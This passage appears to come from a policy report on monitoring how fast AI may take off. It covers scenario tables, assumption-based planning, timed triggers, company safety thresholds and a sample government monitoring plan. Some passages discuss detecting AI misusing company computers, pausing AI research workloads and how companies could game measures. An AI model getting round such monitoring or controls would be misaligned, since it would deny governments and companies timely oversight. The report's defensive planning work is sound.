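AI may not have caused the gap. In work reviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. However, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, and that employers were removing tasks AI can do from their advertisements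 for junior jobs. The change in advertisements is some of the best evidence of reorganised work, because it shows employers changing jobs as well as buying AI tools.

Similarly, in the lab's own data, young people's employment was weaker in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but it had no clear relationship with how often people use AI as a collaborator. All of this is compatible with gradual diffusion, under which some people can still lose their jobs. The slow view would be harder to defend if employment also fell quickly among experienced workers, across many occupations, soon after AI became able to do their work.

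### Expected paths in three scenarios

Most of the cells below are inferences from how each scenario works, because nobody has published forecasts for them. In the first few years, output, productivity and employment follow nearly the same path in a fast take-off inside AI companies as in gradual diffusion. If none of the three changes unusually, that is therefore very weak evidence against a fast take-off inside AI companies, but good evidence that one is not already under way across the economy.

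| Measure | Fast take-off inside AI companies | Fast take-off across the economy | Gradual diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | On trend until very late, then a sudden break | Climbs for several years, with a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | A few points above trend at most |
| Productivity growth | Little change outside the AI industry at first | Rises in exposed industries, then nearly everywhere | Rises slowly, years after investment |
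| Capital's share of income | Continues its old trend | Rises much faster than its old trend | Continues its old trend or rises slightly faster |
| Real interest rates | Rise early only if investors expect the take-off | Rise as growth and returns on capital increase | Rise modestly, if at all |
| Capital's share of the electronics supply chain | Flat until robots spread | Climbs towards 100% | Roughly flat |
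| Investment and computing power | High, with more of the chips going to internal research | Very high, and spreading to factories, robots and power plants | High, then in line with sales |
| Share of firms using AI | Rises at an ordinary pace | Rises quickly | Rises quickly for simple uses |
| Firms reorganised around AI | Few before the break | Most within a few years | A growing minority, over decades |
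| Employment in exposed jobs | Small changes, mainly among the young | Large falls at all ages within a few years | Slow shifts between occupations, starting with new hires |

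## Building a monitoring plan with triggers for action

Economic figures may show little in the early years of a fast take-off, so a government that waited for them to change would probably find out too late to do much. Governments therefore have to decide in advance which earlier indicators they will act on and what they will do, while their advisers still disagree about where AI is heading.

### Signposts and hidden assumptions

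Before 1985, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 per cent of their market to the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that limit and bring in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia" and identified people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser. For Shell this was a signpost, an early event that shows which scenario is under way.

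Peter Schwartz tells this story in the 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, retell it to explain a method they developed at RAND for the US Army. Their planners start from an existing plan instead of a forecast, and take five steps:

1. List the assumptions that would force a change of plan if they turned out to be false. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, calls these "load-bearing".
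2. Work out which of them could fail within the period the plan covers, and how.
3. Define signposts for each, meaning events or readings that plainly show it becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the failure less likely (or more likely, if it would be welcome).
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

A government's AI plan might assume that the models it can test are nearly as good as the ones companies use internally. A good signpost would be a company holding back its best model for more than six months. Negotiating access to internal models would be a shaping action. Rehearsing an emergency plan would be a hedge, because it helps even if the negotiations fail.

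Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be hard to fake and unambiguous, and find ambiguity the harder problem. In one of their scenarios, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's police force. They decided that even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not settle whether this was happening, so someone would have to tally the events for and against it. Evidence about automated research needs a similar tally, since one good experiment chosen by AI shows very little.

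Nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and a story about a company that guessed right is weak evidence. But planning around assumptions suits cases where forecasters disagree about take-off speed, because planners don't have to agree on which future is likely, only on what their plan takes for granted.

### Name the decision

An instruction to "decide each quarter whether to ask ministers to activate the emergency plan" specifies a decision, unlike "monitor AI take-off", because someone would act differently depending on the answer. Sarma and colleagues observe in their April 2026 review that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome.

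A monitoring plan should also match each decision to the evidence it depends on. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Labour policy can wait for observed job losses, provided the government has already funded and built retraining programmes, which takes years. Support for research should continue whatever anyone believes about timing.

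Some decisions need no trigger. Suppose preparing for a fast take-off uses 1 unit of resources, being unprepared for one means losing 20, and preparation prevents the whole loss. Someone who gives a fast take-off a probability of *p* expects preparation to save 20 × *p* units, so it is worthwhile if *p* is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. A forecaster at 10 per cent expects to save 2 units and one at 70 per cent expects to save 14, so both should support preparing now.

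The result depends heavily on how well the preparation works. If it prevents only a quarter of the loss, it is worthwhile only when the probability of a fast take-off is above 20 per cent, and the first forecaster should refuse. Hiring people who can test AI systems is also useful in a slow take-off. If that benefit is worth 0.7 whether take-off is fast or slow, the net cost falls to 0.3 and hiring them is worthwhile when the probability is above 1.5 per cent.

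Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because one can always point to a possible catastrophe. Excessive caution does harm that is harder to see, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that nobody attempts. Anyone using the calculation should quantify that harm too.

Suppose that, with those costs included, a legal limit on automated research costs 8 and would prevent the same loss of 20. The limit is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40 per cent, so the two forecasters now disagree about whether to adopt it. The first forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to move from 10 to 40 per cent. Triggers are most useful for decisions like this one, because the forecasters can agree in advance on what evidence would be enough.

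### Pick a few indicators and record what each side expects

Two or three indicators for each scenario are usually enough. They should come from different sources, so that one company's accounting change can't affect them all, and at least one should be able to provide evidence for a slow take-off. Dewar and colleagues report that business planners find more than six scenarios unwieldy. They also advise against planning for every combination of failed assumptions, since six assumptions can fail in 63 combinations.

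Irrelevant signposts are easy to collect. If the Army is worried about spending its time on toxic clean-ups, it needs to know that a nuclear accident could happen, but it doesn't need a nuclear engineer's list of warning signs. Similarly, an office watching for faster AI research doesn't need to track every delayed data centre.

Before each reading of an indicator, people on both sides should write down how likely they think each possible result is in each scenario, then score their forecasts against the actual result. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. An office with such a record would know whose forecasts to adjust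 and in which direction.

### Set triggers that leave time to act

A trigger needs a number, a source, an action and a person with the authority to take it. Suppose a government measures an indicator every three months, waits two months for the report and takes three months to decide. If an acceleration begins just after a measurement, the decision comes 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 months later. That leaves at least four months to act if the acceleration lasts 12 months, but a six-month acceleration could end two months before the decision.

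| Arrangement | Longest delay | Left of 12 months | Left of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 months | 4 months | None |
| As above, but wait for a second reading to confirm | 11 months | 1 month | None |
| Monthly readings | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Quarterly readings, decision made in advance | 5 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| Monthly readings, two weeks to report, two weeks to decide | 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |

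Deciding in advance what to do saves more time than tripling the number of readings, and it probably costs less. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring many signals frequently, more like financial traders do than like an annual technology review. That will help only if the people receiving the signals can act on them quickly.

The table also makes late action look better than it is, because most of the progress in an acceleration happens in the last months. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times, and the first two doublings take about eight months. A government that responds after eight months still has nine months left, but seven of the nine doublings will happen in that time.

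Dewar and colleagues have a test for whether an action can wait. It can wait if a warning will come early enough to complete the action, or if, without a warning, the organisation could still act fast enough after the assumption had failed. Otherwise the work should start now.

Many important actions fail this test. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. These include protecting AI models from theft by well-funded attackers. New legal powers are also slow to create. No trigger in the table could give enough notice for either, so governments and companies that want them should begin without waiting for one.

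Other actions need preparation now but should wait for a trigger. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads. Governments would need to secure the legal authority, establish the contacts and rehearse the pause beforehand. The trigger should be an early step in the fast scenario, such as AI choosing good experiments, because much of the time available to act will have gone by the time anyone has measured the acceleration itself.

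Early triggers give more false alarms. Suppose one fires 90 per cent of the time in a fast take-off and 30 per cent of the time in a slow one. For the forecaster who gives a fast take-off a 10 per cent chance, three out of four alarms would be false, so an alarm would raise that chance to 25 per cent. That easily justifies a precaution that costs 1, but not the legal limit that costs 8. Early triggers should therefore set off cheap, reversible actions, and expensive actions should require further evidence.

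### Thresholds proposed by researchers and companies

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reassessing a plan, which are AI completing several-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume a long wait for AGI.

Both triggers may be close. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. By Anthropic's measure, the share of its research and development work done with only high-level supervision rose by 25 percentage points between March and August 2026, a pace that would take it past 50 per cent around January 2027. This measure differs slightly from the one in the review and covers only one company. Sarma and colleagues also point out that more automation may only sustain the current pace of progress, so a government should read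 this share together with a measure of speed.

One reason to be wary of "trip wires", which would set off a response automatically, is that AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. On this view, indicators should structure discussion instead of committing anyone to a response. That caution makes sense for drastic measures, since nobody can foresee the circumstances. But the same history can also support committing to responses in advance, because nobody had said what those milestones would change. A reasonable compromise is to make small actions automatic and require a named official to decide on large ones by a deadline, explaining any refusal in writing.

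Chan and colleagues (September 2026) ask companies for information instead of setting thresholds. Some of it, such as how far computing power or long training runs hold research back, would help governments estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. Other information, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of algorithmic improvement, would help them notice the start of one. The rest concerns oversight, including incidents with AI systems used internally. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet precisely defined the start of an intelligence explosion, so a government would have to choose its own thresholds.

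Clymer and colleagues note that many AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, have published safety policies that address autonomous AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

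| Proposed by | Reading | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | AI completes multiweek software projects alone, or automates over half of AI research | Planners revise assumptions about long timelines |
| Clymer and colleagues | Losing AI agents would hurt a company's productivity more than losing half its software engineers and researchers | By then, the company fully understands how it trains and tests its models, and can detect AI misusing its computers |
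| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles because of automation | Stronger security and monitoring, and outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information |

Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and their example suits a staff survey better than a measurement. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is easier to measure but comes late. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress reaches twice its starting speed after about nine months. A government that then took eight months to respond would act when progress was already ten times as fast. The example starts from full automation, which has not happened, so METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled does not mean the company is nine months into that scenario. Anthropic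 suggests that earlier or easier thresholds, with milder consequences, may be sensible.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Governments should use a company's threshold as an indicator and attach their own actions to it.

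### Assign owners, review dates and rules for retirement

Each indicator needs one person responsible for obtaining the reading and reporting when it is missing. That person does not have to work for the planners. Dewar and colleagues give the example of foreign military technology, which intelligence agencies can monitor better than the people who write Army doctrine. The planners still have to check that the monitoring is feasible.

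Review dates should reflect how old the data will be. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering the situation up to 30 days before publication, so something that happens just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months. The company promises an extra analysis if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the 30-day deadline starts only when it makes that determination.

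The owner should also write down in advance when to retire the indicator. Good reasons include that the best systems nearly always pass the test, that the definition has changed too much to compare new readings with old ones, or that there is agreement that both scenarios now imply the same result. The replacement should run alongside the old indicator for at least two readings, so that nobody mistakes the effect of switching measures for a change in AI.

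### How monitoring plans fail

Thresholds tend to change as measurements approach them. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for automated research in two, setting the lower one at full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and the current version has no separate threshold for entry-level work. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity.

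There may have been good reasons for each change, and Anthropic publishes its old versions, so outsiders can check them. A government should also publish old versions of its plan, keep scoring the old threshold for a year after replacing it, and record how close the reading was to that threshold when it made the change.

A benchmark in a monitoring plan can become saturated within months. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below experts, and hoped it would last far longer than ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated in September. A plan that relied on FrontierMath in April would have needed a replacement indicator five months later.

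Companies can also game the measures. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta entered a public ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that was optimised for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. Once a trigger has legal consequences, companies will also have a reason to score low. For example, a company could keep its automated share at 49 per cent by having staff briefly approve each result. An auditor would be more likely to notice this by comparing the figure with how the company divides its computing power.

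A vivid scenario can lead an office to neglect the others. An office that has spent a year rehearsing an intelligence explosion may interpret every new model as the start of one, while an office used to slow adoption may dismiss the same model as another product. Assigning a different person to argue for each scenario at every review would help. The plan should also specify what evidence would allow the office to stand down, because people who expect gradual change will eventually stop supporting a plan that can only escalate.

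Finally, officials may be too reassured by a lack of warning signs. CSET concluded from its workshop that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Suppose an indicator has a 70 per cent chance of showing no warning in the first six months of a fast take-off, because companies report late, and a 90 per cent chance in a slow one. Six months without a warning would lower the probability of a fast take-off only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, which is still above the 5 per cent at which preparing is worthwhile. A missing report is even weaker evidence, and the plan should never record it as "no change".

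### A sample plan

This plan is for a small government office that decides each quarter whether to ask ministers to use emergency powers they have already prepared. The expectations and triggers are examples, and people from both camps should replace them with their own. The trigger of 3 for the pace of progress is just above METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic, so measurement error alone is unlikely to set it off.

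| Indicator | Latest reading | Fast view, end of 2027 | Slow view, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Time horizon at 50% success | About a working week | Ten weeks or more | Two to ten weeks, on tidy tasks |
| B. Expert verdicts on AI-run research | Both papers rejected | Experts accept most | Experts accept few |
| C. Research work AI does with only high-level supervision | 26% at Anthropic | Over 80%, and people do far fewer tasks | 50 to 70%, and people do as many tasks as before |
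| D. Pace of AI progress compared with the pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times at Anthropic | Over 4 times and rising | 1.5 to 2.5 times and level |
| E. Gap between internal and released models | No regular figures | Over six months | Under three months |
| F. Computing power for internal AI agents compared with customers | No regular figures | Internal use grows faster | Both grow together |
| G. Time from reliable AI to reorganised work, by occupation | Not yet measured | Falling below two years | Many years |
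| H. Readings missing or over 30 days late | Two (E and F) | More, as companies become secretive | Few |

The office would reduce its readings to twice a year if D stayed below 1.5 at every leading company for a year and experts were still rejecting the papers in B. No company regularly publishes the figures for E and F, so trigger H would fire on the first day and the office would begin by asking companies for those figures.

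| Indicator | Trigger | Action | Owner and timing | Retire when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three working weeks | Revise plans that assume long timelines | Technical analyst, quarterly | The best systems pass nearly every task |
| B | Experts accept two of six papers without knowing which are AI's | Move to monthly readings and rehearse the emergency plan | National testing body, twice a year | Experts accept AI and human papers equally often |
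| C | 50% at any leading company | Obtain the list of tasks people still do | Company liaison, quarterly | The company changes its definition and can't revise old figures |
| D | 3 times at one company, or 2 times at two | Ministers decide within 14 days whether to use their powers | Outside auditor, monthly if possible | No index can link old and new models |
| E | Over six months | Seek access to test the internal model | National testing body, quarterly | Companies give permanent access |
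| F | Internal use grows twice as fast as customers' use for two quarters | Take extra readings of C and D | Outside auditor, quarterly | Companies can no longer separate the two uses |
| G | Under two years in any large occupation | Start the retraining and income support already planned | Labour ministry, yearly | Most large occupations have reorganised |
| H | Two at once | Ask the companies why, and take no comfort from the other indicators until they answer | Head of the office, monthly | Never |
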